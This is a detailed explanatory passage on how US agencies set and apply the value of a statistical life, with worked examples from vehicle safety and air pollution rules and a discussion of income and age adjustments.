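| 1993 | $2.5 million | $5.6 million | First figure |
| 2002 | $3.0 million | $5.5 million | Inflation |
| 2008 | $5.8 million | $9.0 million | Five newer studies |
| 2011 | $6.2 million | $9.2 million | Inflation and incomes |
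| 2012 (set in 2013) | $9.1 million | $12.8 million | Nine CFOI wage studies |
| 2025 | $14.2 million | $14.2 million | Inflation and incomes |

Most of the real increase came in two steps, in 2008 and 2013, when the department changed the studies it relied on. A safety rule that cost $7 million per life saved would have exceeded the department's figure in 2011 but fallen below it in 2013, though travelers' attitudes to risk had presumably changed very little.

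The department still uses the same nine studies. In *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, Putnam and Coes (2021) told analysts to calculate later values from the 2012 figure, and said the department would revise the document only when the method changed significantly. Today's $14.2 million figure therefore depends on what American workers earned for risky jobs in the 1990s and early 2000s.

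Many rules prevent deaths years after they take effect, and people will probably be richer by then. The 2013 guidance therefore raises the VSL by 1.07% a year, the projected growth in real median wages. A death prevented in 2032 counts as $9.1 million × 1.0107^20, or $11.3 million, before the analyst discounts it to a present value.

### Injuries and uncertainty

Crashes injure far more people than they kill, but studies of what people would pay to avoid injury mostly give a single value for an average injury that causes a missed day of work. The department therefore values injuries as fractions of the VSL. Researchers estimated how much of a victim's remaining healthy life each type of injury takes away and grouped the results by the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which ranks injuries by severity.

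| Injury | Fraction of the VSL | Value at $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14.2 million |

These fractions can determine whether a rule passes. Suppose a rule costs $50 million and prevents two deaths and 20 serious injuries. The injuries count as 20 × 0.105, or 2.1 deaths, so the rule costs $12.2 million per equivalent death and passes. If only the deaths counted, it would cost $25 million per death and fail. Because the fractions measure lost health rather than willingness to pay, the department asks analysts to report the values for injuries and deaths both separately and together.

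The Department of Transportation also requires analysts to repeat their calculations with a low and a high VSL. In 2012 dollars these are $5.2 million and $12.9 million, which would be about $8 million and $20 million if they grew as fast as the main figure. The range comes from the 2012 study by Kniesner and colleagues that followed the same workers over time, and it contains the estimates from the other eight studies. In 2011 the department recommended a full probability distribution for the value of preventing deaths and injuries, with a standard deviation of 45%. It dropped this two years later because it could not reliably tell how probable any particular VSL was.

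A rule that costs $10 million per life saved would pass under the department's main figure but fail under its low one. The department leaves such cases to its officials' judgment. Trottenberg and Rivkin wrote in 2013 that its values "do not establish a threshold dividing justifiable from unjustifiable actions". The values indicate only where officials can be more or less confident that a measure will do more good than harm. The department therefore does not recommend using $14.2 million as a strict cutoff.

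### The EPA's older evidence

The EPA's default VSL is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and applies to people of every age and income. It goes back to a 1997 report to Congress on the benefits and costs of the Clean Air Act, which drew on 21 wage-risk studies and five stated-preference studies. The EPA added the figure to its guidelines in 2000. All 26 studies predate the wage research that used the CFOI's better data on job risks.

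Analysts convert the default to the year of their analysis. Consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2006 and 2025, so adjusting the default for inflation alone gives about $11.8 million in 2025 dollars. Fortune (2026) gives the agency's recent figure as about $11.7 million but does not specify which year's dollars it uses.

For several years from 2004, the EPA's Office of Air and Radiation used a lower value for air pollution: $5.5 million in 1999 dollars, or $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, which was 11% below the agency's default. The $5.5 million figure was the midpoint between $1 million, the 25th percentile of estimates in a pooled study by Mrozek and Taylor, and $10 million, the 75th percentile in Viscusi and Aldy's review. The EPA later cited a third pooled study as further support. It never wrote the value into its official guidance or sent it to outside scientists for review, and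 it eventually returned to the default for all its rules.

A more thorough revision began with a white paper in 2010. The EPA's economists counted more than 80 studies and proposed criteria for choosing among them and methods for combining them, but not a new number. They also thought there was now enough evidence to add an extra amount for cancer deaths, and they asked whether the agency should count what people would pay to protect others as well as themselves. The Science Advisory Board, the agency's panel of outside experts, finished reviewing the paper in 2011. The EPA says it revised its estimates in response, but it still recommends $7.4 million. In January 2026 the EPA still described new guidance as work in progress on its website.

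### The White House's instructions

Both agencies work under Executive Order 12866, which replaced the Reagan order in 1993. OMB reviews their important rules, and its Circular A-4 explains how to analyze them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the circular's 2003 version mentions academic estimates of $1 million to $10 million but recommends no particular VSL, which leaves agencies free to choose different ones. The circular does say that the VSL should not vary with age, and it tells agencies to discount future benefits and costs at both 3% and 7% a year.

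The discount rate can matter more than the choice between the two agencies' figures. If the VSL stays at $14.2 million, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as $5.9 million at 3% and $1.9 million at 7%.

In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 2003 version, as the Office of Management and Budget announced in *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4, “Regulatory Analysis”* (2023). The draft of the new version had proposed a default discount rate of 1.7%, at which the same death would count as $8.6 million. It also encouraged agencies to give extra weight to gains for poorer people and to consider effects outside the United States. Cordes, one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, describes his objections in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). He thought 1.7% was too precise and probably too low, because it reflected years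 in which government policy had held interest rates down. He also wanted agencies to show separately who gains and who loses, because a weighted total mixes efficiency with fairness.

The new version applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and to most final rules from January 1, 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump ordered its withdrawal on January 31, 2025, and the Office of Management and Budget reinstated the 2003 version on February 12. Trump's order also limited the total added cost of new regulations in fiscal year 2025 to zero, with some exceptions, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *EO Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*. This limit ignores benefits, so a rule could easily pass a test based on the VSL and still exceed the limit.

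The 2003 circular remains in force. OMB's list of memoranda showed no further change to it by late June 2026, and reviews under Executive Order 12866 were continuing in July, according to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for base year 2025, and the EPA's default is still $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. But the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program reports in *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) that the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing soot and ozone in January 2026.

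### Why the two figures differ

Adjusted only for inflation, the EPA's default is $11.8 million in 2025 dollars, $2.4 million (17%) below the Department of Transportation's figure. About $1.4 million of the gap arises because the department also adjusts for growth in real earnings since 2012. The remaining $1.0 million comes from the choice of studies. In 2012 dollars, the EPA's 26 older studies give $8.4 million and the department's nine newer ones give $9.1 million, a difference of less than 10%.

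The gap may be smaller in practice, because the EPA has also allowed for income growth in some of its analyses. In 2011 its income elasticity was close to the 0.55 that the Department of Transportation then used. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the department's measure of earnings, the EPA's default would be about $12.4 million in 2025 dollars, 13% below the department's figure.

The EPA knew about much of the newer research. Its 2010 white paper had identified eight of the 15 studies that the Department of Transportation considered, and an EPA economist sat on the department's panel. But the two agencies change their figures in different ways. Senior officials at the department could adopt a new VSL by memorandum after consulting five economists. The EPA had once used a value that no outside scientist had reviewed, so it decided to keep its old default until a new one had passed both internal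 review and the Science Advisory Board. That policy makes another improvised figure like the air office's $5.5 million less likely, but it has left the agency with a default based on a 1997 report.

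## How does the figure decide a safety or pollution rule, and when does it not?

The 17% difference between the two agencies' figures matters only for rules that come close to breaking even, and many do not. In 2024 NHTSA ordered carmakers to fit better automatic brakes, at a cost per life saved of about a twentieth of the VSL. Ten years earlier it ordered rear-view cameras at a cost per life saved well above the VSL. Congress had required both rules, so NHTSA could not use the VSL to reject either one, but it did use the VSL to help decide how strict to make the braking rule.

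### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and brakes if the driver has not. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had one, because 20 carmakers had promised in 2016 to fit them. But the promise covered only low speeds, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 miles per hour. The 2024 rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, requires systems that work at higher speeds and stop for pedestrians, including in the dark.

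NHTSA expected most vehicles to need only new software, which would cost $282 million a year. Another 5% would need an extra radar, adding $72 million a year. Together these come to $354 million a year in 2020 dollars, or about $22 per vehicle if Americans buy 16 million a year.

NHTSA estimated the benefits by counting the deaths and injuries that the systems would prevent over the lifetimes of one year's new vehicles.

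| Outcome | Number prevented | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 20,538 | $66,000 | $1.36 billion |
| Moderate injury | 2,976 | $505,000 | $1.50 billion |
| Serious injury | 689 | $2.17 million | $1.50 billion |
| Severe injury | 94 | $3.83 million | $0.36 billion |
| Critical injury | 24 | $6.41 million | $0.15 billion |
| Death | 362 | $11.94 million | $4.32 billion |
| All | | | $9.19 billion |

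The value for a death is slightly above the department's VSL at the time, which was $11.6 million, because NHTSA adds costs such as emergency services, lawyers and traffic jams. Deaths account for less than half of the total.

Buyers pay for the brakes up front, but the benefits arrive over the life of the car, so NHTSA discounts them. The benefits are worth $7.61 billion at a 3% annual discount rate and $6.18 billion at 7%. After subtracting the cost, the net benefits are $7.26 billion and $5.82 billion, respectively.

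Dividing $9.19 billion by $11.94 million gives 770 "equivalent lives" saved, in which injuries count as fractions of a death. Discounting reduces these to 638 at 3% and 517 at 7%, so each equivalent life saved costs between $550,000 and $680,000. If only deaths counted, each life saved would cost about $1.2 million to $1.5 million, still far below the VSL.

The 2021 infrastructure law required NHTSA to mandate automatic braking, so the agency had to decide only how strict to make the rule. It compared four options.

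| What the system must handle | Equivalent lives saved | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles ahead | 314 to 388 | $3.40 billion to $4.28 billion |
| Also pedestrians in daylight | 384 to 473 | $4.23 billion to $5.30 billion |
| Also pedestrians in the dark (chosen) | 517 to 638 | $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion |
| Also pedestrians when the car is turning | 555 to 684 | $4.18 billion to $5.73 billion |

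The strictest option would have saved the most lives, and it would have passed the test at an average cost of roughly $4 million per equivalent life. But NHTSA assumed that it would need two more cameras per vehicle. The figures imply an added cost of about $2.1 billion for 38 to 46 more equivalent lives, or $45 million to $55 million each, which is about four times the VSL. An agency that looked only at the average cost would still have approved the strictest option.

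About two-thirds of the people the rule saves are pedestrians, who have no say in which brakes a driver buys. NHTSA noted that published safety ratings had encouraged carmakers to protect people inside their cars, but doubted that ratings would work as quickly for people outside them. This externality gives the rule a stronger justification than its benefits to drivers alone would.

Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule. Their trade association challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, describes the case as on hold while the government reconsiders. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in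 which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

By the 2024 estimate, the new systems would prevent up to 362 deaths for each model year that has them, or fewer if some carmakers would have complied early anyway. The recent tests cast some doubt on that estimate, which assumed that software alone would be enough for 95% of vehicles. Still, at the 7% discount rate, the cost could rise seventeenfold before it exceeded the benefits.

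### Rear-view cameras

A 2008 law named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old killed by a reversing car, required the Department of Transportation to improve drivers' view behind their vehicles by 2011. The department missed the deadline, and safety advocates, including the boy's father, sued. According to the advocates' account, *Rear Visibility Standard* (2014), the department issued the rule one day before an appeals court was due to hear the case.

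Reversing cars and other light vehicles killed about 210 people a year, and tests suggested that cameras would prevent 28% to 33% of such crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) therefore estimated that cameras would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one, around 2054. But carmakers were already adding cameras, and NHTSA projected that 73% of new vehicles would have them by 2018 without the rule. It therefore credited the rule only with the cameras on the other 27%, which would prevent 13 to 15 deaths and 1,125 to 1,332 injuries a year.

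GAO's *Department of Transportation* (2014), a review by Congress's audit office, puts the cost at about $45 for a vehicle that already had a suitable screen and up to $142 for one that did not. The total for the remaining 27% of vehicles was $546 million to $620 million a year. The benefits that NHTSA could express in dollars, including fewer dented bumpers, were $265 million to $396 million. The rule's costs therefore exceeded these benefits by $150 million to $355 million a year.

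Dividing the cost by the deaths prevented alone gives $36 million to $48 million per life. When injuries and property damage are also counted, NHTSA's figures imply a cost per equivalent life of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times the VSL. The libertarian Cato Institute's *NHTSA's Rearview Camera Mandate* reports a cost of 1.5 to more than 3 times an earlier VSL of $6.1 million.

The forecast of what carmakers would do anyway made little difference to this result. When NHTSA instead assumed that only 59% of vehicles would have had cameras without government pressure, costs rose to between $827 million and $924 million and benefits to between $398 million and $595 million, so costs still exceeded benefits by about the same proportion.

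NHTSA defended the rule partly by pointing to benefits it had not priced. Children under five account for 31% of these deaths, and the driver is often a parent or another relative, whose suffering the VSL does not measure. Claims Journal's *Can a federal regulation be worthwhile if its monetized costs exceed its monetized benefits?* (2014) adds that some research puts the VSL for children at about $18 million, roughly double the department's standard figure in 2013. If young children's share of the injuries is similar to their share of the deaths, doubling the VSL for them raises the safety benefits by about a third, which is still not enough to cover the cost.

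Easier driving is a more promising way to make up the shortfall, which is about $35 to $82 for each vehicle the rule affected. Many drivers would probably pay that much for easier parking over the life of a car. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) sees the camera as a good whose value people may not appreciate until they have used it, in which case asking them beforehand what they would pay gives too low an answer. Carmakers were also already fitting cameras to most vehicles. But the rule affected the vehicles whose makers had not expected buyers to want a camera enough to justify fitting one.

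Regulators can defend almost any rule by appealing to unpriced benefits unless someone works out, as here, how large those benefits would have to be. The White House's instructions leave room for such appeals. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that Reagan's order told agencies to make sure that benefits "outweigh" costs, while the order in force since 1993 says that benefits must "justify" costs. In the camera case, however, the statute let NHTSA choose the cheapest effective way to show drivers what was behind them, but did not let it refuse to act because the cost per life saved was too high.

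### From soot to dollars

Car safety regulators can count crashes, but the EPA has to estimate deaths from air pollution statistically because death certificates don't attribute deaths to power stations. This adds several steps before the EPA can apply the VSL.

The EPA's most important estimates concern PM2.5, fine particles less than 2.5 micrometers across that are commonly known as soot. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the research institute Resources for the Future, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) note that most of the benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades have come from fewer deaths from fine particles and ozone. In 2024 the EPA lowered its annual standard for PM2.5 from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air, which it estimated would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032.

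The usual formula for such an estimate is

deaths prevented = N × m × (1 − e^(−β × Δ))

where N is the number of people exposed, m is their annual death rate, Δ is the fall in the concentration of particles, and β measures how strongly the death rate responds to the concentration.

Consider a city with 1 million adults, of whom 10 in 1,000 die each year, and suppose that its air improves from the old standard to the new one:

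1. The concentration falls by 3 micrograms per cubic meter. In practice the EPA predicts the change with a computer model of how emissions travel and react in the air.
2. The value of β comes from studies that follow large groups of people in cleaner and dirtier places for years. Pope and colleagues found in 2019 that the death rate of American adults was about 12% higher for each additional 10 micrograms. This makes β equal to ln(1.12)/10, or 0.0113, so a fall of 3 micrograms lowers the death rate by 3.3%.
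3. Without the improvement 10,000 of the adults would die in a year, so the cleaner air prevents about 334 deaths.
4. At the EPA's default VSL, $11.8 million in 2025 dollars, preventing those deaths is worth $3.94 billion.
5. The body takes time to respond to cleaner air. The EPA has usually assumed that 30% of the deaths prevented fall in the first year, 50% in the next four years and 20% in the 15 years after that. Discounting the later ones at 3% a year reduces the total to $3.57 billion, and discounting at 7% reduces it to $3.22 billion.

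The average adult's annual risk of death falls by about 3 in 10,000, which is small enough for a single VSL to make sense. The result depends much more on β than on which agency's VSL the analyst uses. If the death rate rises by only 6% for each 10 micrograms, the same improvement prevents 173 deaths and is worth $1.85 billion, about half as much.

The 2024 standard has a proportionally much smaller effect nationally, because most Americans already breathed air cleaner than 12 micrograms. The 4,500 deaths are about 0.15% of the roughly 3 million in the United States each year. The EPA put the net benefits in 2032 at up to $46 billion, or about $10 million per death prevented, so the VSL accounts for nearly all of the benefits. The agency also reported a return of up to $77 per dollar spent, which implies a cost of about $600 million. At $10 million per death, the standard would cover that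 cost if it prevented only about 60 deaths a year.

### What the statutes allow

The EPA could not legally use this result to choose the standard. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set national air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this wording bars the agency from considering costs when it sets those standards. Industry groups had argued that an expensive standard could harm health by making people poorer. Justice Scalia answered that Congress had expressly mentioned costs in many other parts of the act, and would not have granted so important a power in vague language here. States may still consider costs when deciding how to meet the standard, for example when choosing which factories must cut their emissions.

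The agency still publishes a benefit-cost analysis of each standard because the White House requires one. Hubbell and Krupnick call these analyses a critical part of the public case for a rule, even when they cannot be its legal basis. The EPA's announcement of the 2024 standard gave the $46 billion and the 4,500 deaths in its first paragraph.

The Safe Drinking Water Act, by contrast, has since 1996 required the EPA to publish the costs and benefits of a proposed limit on a contaminant and to say whether the benefits justify the costs. If they do not, the agency may choose a weaker limit than the strictest feasible one. It used this power for arsenic in 2001. The strictest feasible limit, 3 micrograms per liter, would have cost about $700 million to $790 million a year for benefits of $210 million to $490 million. The EPA chose 10 micrograms, at which it estimated costs of $180 million to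 $206 million and benefits of $140 million to $198 million. The gap was small enough for the agency to argue that benefits it had not priced made up the difference.

Other statutes fall between these two. In a 1981 case about cotton dust in textile mills, the Supreme Court held that under the law on toxic substances at work, a limit only has to be feasible, so OSHA did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, because Congress had told it to act only if regulation was "appropriate and necessary". The Court did not require the EPA to formally compare costs and benefits in dollars.

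The mercury case also raised the question of which benefits should count. The EPA estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could put a dollar value on only $4 million to $6 million of benefits from reducing the toxic emissions themselves. But the equipment used to reduce them would also remove fine particles, and counting the deaths this prevented raised the benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. The Court did not decide whether the EPA could rely on these side effects, which economists call co-benefits. In principle, a benefit-cost analysis should include every significant benefit and cost of a rule, intended or not.

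### The gas turbine rule

In January 2026 the EPA issued emission limits for new gas turbines, the engines that drive many power stations. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form ozone and fine particles in the air. The Clean Air Act tells the agency to consider cost when it sets limits for new equipment of this kind. Unlike with an air quality standard, a comparison of costs and benefits could therefore lawfully have some influence on this rule.

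The rule's economic analysis estimated what the limits would cost industry but put no dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles. The EPA wrote that it would keep counting emissions but stop monetizing their effects "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling to properly monetize those impacts". The agency kept its default VSL, and the change applies only to these two pollutants. Some accounts wrongly described the EPA as setting the value of a life at zero.

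In one respect, though, the change goes further than a VSL of zero would. If the EPA had only refused to put a price on deaths, its analysis would still include the number of deaths the rule prevents, and readers could multiply that number by whatever value they liked. Hubbell and Krupnick report that the agency does not quantify the health benefits. It calculates tons of pollution but not the deaths prevented, so a comparison of the rule's costs and benefits in dollars gives those deaths no value.

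The EPA's main reason was uncertainty. It wrote that its past practice gave the public "a false sense of precision", particularly now that pollution has fallen and the remaining effects are harder to measure. It also objected to publishing single estimates instead of ranges. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the agency has published ranges for decades. Its software reports percentiles for the number of deaths and their value. For deaths from fine particles, it has often given two totals from two studies and warned readers not to average them. In the 2000s, on the National Academies' recommendation, it also asked outside experts how uncertain they were about the link between particles and deaths. It used their answers in dozens of later analyses.

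Hubbell is not a neutral source, since he led the EPA team that developed the software, but the record he describes is public. If the problem is that single estimates look too precise, the EPA can solve it by publishing ranges. Circular A-4, the White House guidance still in force, calls for both central estimates and full ranges of uncertainty. The EPA also applied its new caution only to benefits. In its analysis of the turbine rule, it included cost estimates after discussing their uncertainty in six lines and concluding that they may be too high.

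Leaving out an uncertain benefit treats it as zero, which is usually a poor estimate. The expected number of deaths prevented already accounts for the chance that the true number is small. If an analyst thinks a rule is equally likely to prevent 100 deaths or none, the expected number is 50. Zero would be right only if the analyst were sure that the rule would prevent no deaths. Uncertainty matters most when a rule's benefits and costs are close, because a modest error can then reverse the result. On the EPA's upper estimate, the benefits of the 2024 soot standard were far above its costs.

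The agency's second argument is stronger. It questioned whether cleaner air brings any benefit in places that already meet the national standard, which it described as widely understood to mark "the divide between clean air and air with an unacceptable level of pollution". Resources for the Future answers that the standard reflects a policy judgment about an adequate margin of safety, not a level below which particles are harmless. When the EPA tightened the standard in 2024, it said that studies continued to show effects on death rates, with no threshold below which those effects disappear. Some research suggests that each microgram does more harm at low concentrations than at high ones. But the EPA also said at the time that the relationship is less certain below about 8 micrograms, where there is less evidence. That is a good reason to report the benefits above and below this level separately,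 as the agency has done in the past.

Its third argument was that reductions in fine particles and ozone had accounted for most of the benefits of many rules aimed at other pollutants. This is the dispute over co-benefits again, and the argument is weak against the turbine rule because limiting nitrogen oxides is one of the main ways to reduce ozone.

Not all critics of the EPA's older methods welcomed the change. Susan Dudley, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under George W. Bush, had argued in 2013 that official estimates of the benefits of reducing fine particles were too confident. When The Regulatory Review collected experts' reactions in February 2026, she complained that the new rule fails to reform how the EPA calculates those benefits. The law professor Caroline Cecot objected that the administration was giving too little weight to human health. Dudley and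 Cecot view the old estimates differently, but neither is satisfied with dropping them. A skeptic who thinks the EPA exaggerated the effect of particles on death rates needs a better value of β, and the turbine analysis does not provide one.

### How much the cost of saving a life varies

The cost per death prevented varied greatly among the soot, braking and camera rules. The table shows each rule's cost, in the same year's dollars as the original analysis, divided by the number of deaths it was expected to prevent. It doesn't count prevented injuries or other benefits.

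| Rule | Cost per year | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot standard (2024) | About $600 million | Up to 4,500 | $0.13 million or more |
| Automatic braking (2024) | $354 million | 362 | $1.0 million |
| Rear-view cameras (2014) | $546 million to $620 million | 13 to 15 | $36 million to $48 million |

By these figures, preventing a death with cameras cost about 300 times as much as preventing one with the soot standard. The comparison is rough, because injuries matter a great deal in car crashes and the soot figure uses the EPA's highest estimate of deaths, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

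Larger surveys have found the same pattern. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures, from vaccines to factory filters. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, in 1993 dollars. The usual value of a statistical life year would have been about $250,000 to $300,000 in the same dollars. The typical medical or injury measure therefore cost far less than this threshold, while the typical measure against toxic substances cost about ten times the threshold.

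In 1996, Tengs and the risk analyst John Graham followed this up with a study of 185 measures that together cost the country $21.4 billion a year. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could save about 60,000 more lives a year, roughly doubling the total. This is the best practical argument for applying one threshold everywhere. When one agency spends $50 million to prevent a death while another rejects a measure that would prevent one for $1 million, shifting money from the first to the second would save more lives at no extra cost.

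The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that many of the expensive measures against toxic substances in this research were proposals that no agency had ever adopted, so they could not be evidence of wasted money. Some may even show that the government rejected bad ideas. Many also targeted pollutants with effects other than death, such as illness and damage to wildlife, which a cost per year of life does not count. Her criticism weakens the claim that regulators routinely overspend, but some expensive measures do go into force, as the camera rule did.

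The government also could not simply have moved the money from one measure to another, because car buyers pay for cameras, and power companies and their customers pay for cleaner chimneys. Canceling the camera rule would have left about $600 million a year with car buyers, and very little of it would have gone toward reducing soot.

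## Is one average figure a fair basis for decisions about other people's risk?

US agencies generally use the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for every expected death that a rule prevents, regardless of the income or age of the people at risk. Some critics want the VSL to vary with income or age. Others, who worry about who pays for a rule or about risks that fall heavily on a few people, would mostly keep the figure but change how agencies use it. Only critics who believe that life has no price would reject the VSL altogether.

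### Income

Richer people will pay more to reduce their risk of death, so an agency that followed willingness to pay would spend less on protecting the poor. Suppose someone on the median income has a VSL of $10 million, and the VSL rises in proportion to income. A person who earns half the median has a VSL of $5 million and would pay $50 to reduce her risk by 1 in 100,000. A person who earns twice the median has a VSL of $20 million and would pay $200. Agencies use one figure for everyone, in this case $10 million, so they value the reduction at $100 for both people.

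Many people would find it offensive to use different figures for different people. The legal scholar Matthew Adler thinks protection from lethal risks should not depend on what a person can afford (Duke Law, 2026). Kniesner and Viscusi, in *A Tale of the Tails*, also defend a single figure, arguing that the government should be willing to spend the same amount to prevent an expected death in any group.

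Using an average figure can hurt poorer people when they have to pay for the safety themselves. Suppose a drinking-water rule lowers the risk of everyone in a poor town by 1 in 100,000 and adds $80 to each person's water bill. At the average VSL, the benefit is $100 per person, so the rule passes. But if the residents earn half the median income, the reduction is worth only $50 to them, and by their own judgment the rule leaves each of them $30 worse off. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* argues that average values can force people to spend more on reducing risk than they would like.

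If the shareholders of a polluting company pay the $80 instead, the residents get a benefit worth $50 to them for free. Using the average VSL is then a hidden transfer from the shareholders to the residents. The residents would have preferred the $80 in cash, but that was not an option. Whether a single figure is fair to poorer people therefore depends largely on who pays for the rule.

### Distributional weights

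Some economists would make such transfers explicit. An extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so they multiply each group's benefits and costs by a distributional weight before adding them up. The Biden administration's 2023 version of Circular A-4, since withdrawn, used the formula

weight = (group's income / median income)^(−ε)

where ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If ε is 1, a dollar counts double for someone on half the median income and half for someone on twice the median.

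Suppose a rule gives 1,000 people who earn $150,000 a benefit worth $100 each, and costs 1,000 people who earn $37,500 $60 each.

| | Richer group | Poorer group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | +$100,000 | −$60,000 | +$40,000 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 2 | |
| Weighted | +$50,000 | −$120,000 | −$70,000 |

The rule passes an ordinary benefit-cost test and fails a weighted one.

Applying the same weights to each group's own VSL gives $20 million × 0.5 for the richer group and $5 million × 2 for the poorer one, or $10 million in both cases. An agency that uses one VSL for everybody is therefore already using weights, as Farrow (2021) points out in *When All Lives Matter Equally*. *Valuing lives equally* works in the other direction, starting from the principle that all lives count equally and deriving weights proportional to 1 divided by each person's VSL.

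But when agencies use a single VSL, they weight the safety benefits and not the costs. In the poor town, they count $50 worth of safety as $100 but still count the $80 on the water bill as $80. If both had a weight of 2, the benefit would be $100 and the cost $160, so the rule would fail, which matches what the residents would have chosen.

The 2023 circular set ε at 1.4, which gives a weight of 4.7 at an income of $25,000 and less than 0.1 at $400,000. If agencies had also applied these weights to a uniform VSL of $10 million, preventing an expected death would have been worth $47 million among people with incomes of $25,000 and about $270,000 among people with incomes of $1 million. The final version told agencies not to do this, because a uniform VSL already contains weights. This is exactly right only if the VSL's income elasticity is also 1.4, and many American estimates are between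 0.5 and 0.7. Equitable Growth (2025) published a proposal to keep all weights between 0.2 and 5, so that no group's costs and benefits almost disappear from the total.

The choice of ε is also hard to defend with evidence. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) argues that people's choices show which outcomes they prefer but not how much better off those outcomes make them. Economists therefore cannot learn from behavior alone how much less a dollar is worth to a rich person than to a poor one, and have to choose the weights by judgment. Counting every dollar equally is more familiar, but it is also a judgment.

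Many economists would rather leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. With a weight of 4.7, the government could justify charging median earners $4 to give a poor household something worth $1, although a $2 cash transfer would leave both sides better off. This is a strong argument against large weights when the government is willing to make the transfer, but when it isn't, poorer people go without. Agencies can deal with part of the problem without weights by checking whether the people who pay for a rule are the people it protects, and whether they would think it worth the price.

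### Age

In 2002 the EPA estimated the benefits of Clear Skies, a Bush administration proposal to cut emissions from power stations. NACAA (2003), an association of air pollution agencies, gives the main estimate of its health benefits in 2020 as $93 billion and an alternative estimate as $11 billion. The alternative used a lower VSL for older people. According to Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003), it was $2.3 million for people over 70 and $3.7 million for everyone younger, a cut of about 37%. (Kniesner and Viscusi put the dividing line at 65.)

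About three-quarters of the people whose lives the proposal would save were over 65. Based on Kniesner and Viscusi's figures, a 37% cut in the VSL for this group lowers the total value of the deaths prevented in 2010 by 28%, from $48.2 billion to $34.7 billion, so most of the fall from $93 billion to $11 billion must have had other causes. The EPA's alternative estimate also assumed that long-term exposure to soot causes no deaths, which removed about 40% of the deaths. It also used a lower VSL for younger adults than the main estimate did.

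The public objected mainly to the discount for age. At a hearing in Los Angeles, demonstrators wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. The EPA's administrator, Christie Whitman, soon promised that the agency would not use the adjustment in its decisions. On May 30, 2003, John Graham, by then head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told all agencies to stop using it.

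The evidence for the age discount was weak. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003) traces it to a 1982 British survey by the economist Michael Jones-Lee, who told a newspaper that he "certainly wouldn't argue for" the figure. A 2002 study by Resources for the Future found no meaningful difference by age in what people would pay to reduce their risk of death.

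American wage studies show a different pattern. In 2022 dollars, the VSL rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62, roughly following lifetime earnings. An agency that applied these figures by age would value an 18-year-old's safety at less than half of a 46-year-old's, which few people on either side of the Clear Skies dispute would have wanted.

The better argument for considering age is that younger people have more years to lose. An American aged 20 can expect to live about 58 more years, and one aged 75 about 12. Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, imagined a fire chief with one pump who can save either 11 nursing home residents or 10 toddlers, and thought the chief should obviously save the toddlers. The Center for Effective Government replied that a real town would have enough pumps. That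 reply doesn't address the choice between them, which matters because no government can afford every measure that would save a life.

Some philosophers defend a related principle called "fair innings", which holds that everyone has a claim to reach a normal lifespan and a weaker claim to public help after that. Favoring the young also differs from favoring the rich, because every old person was once young.

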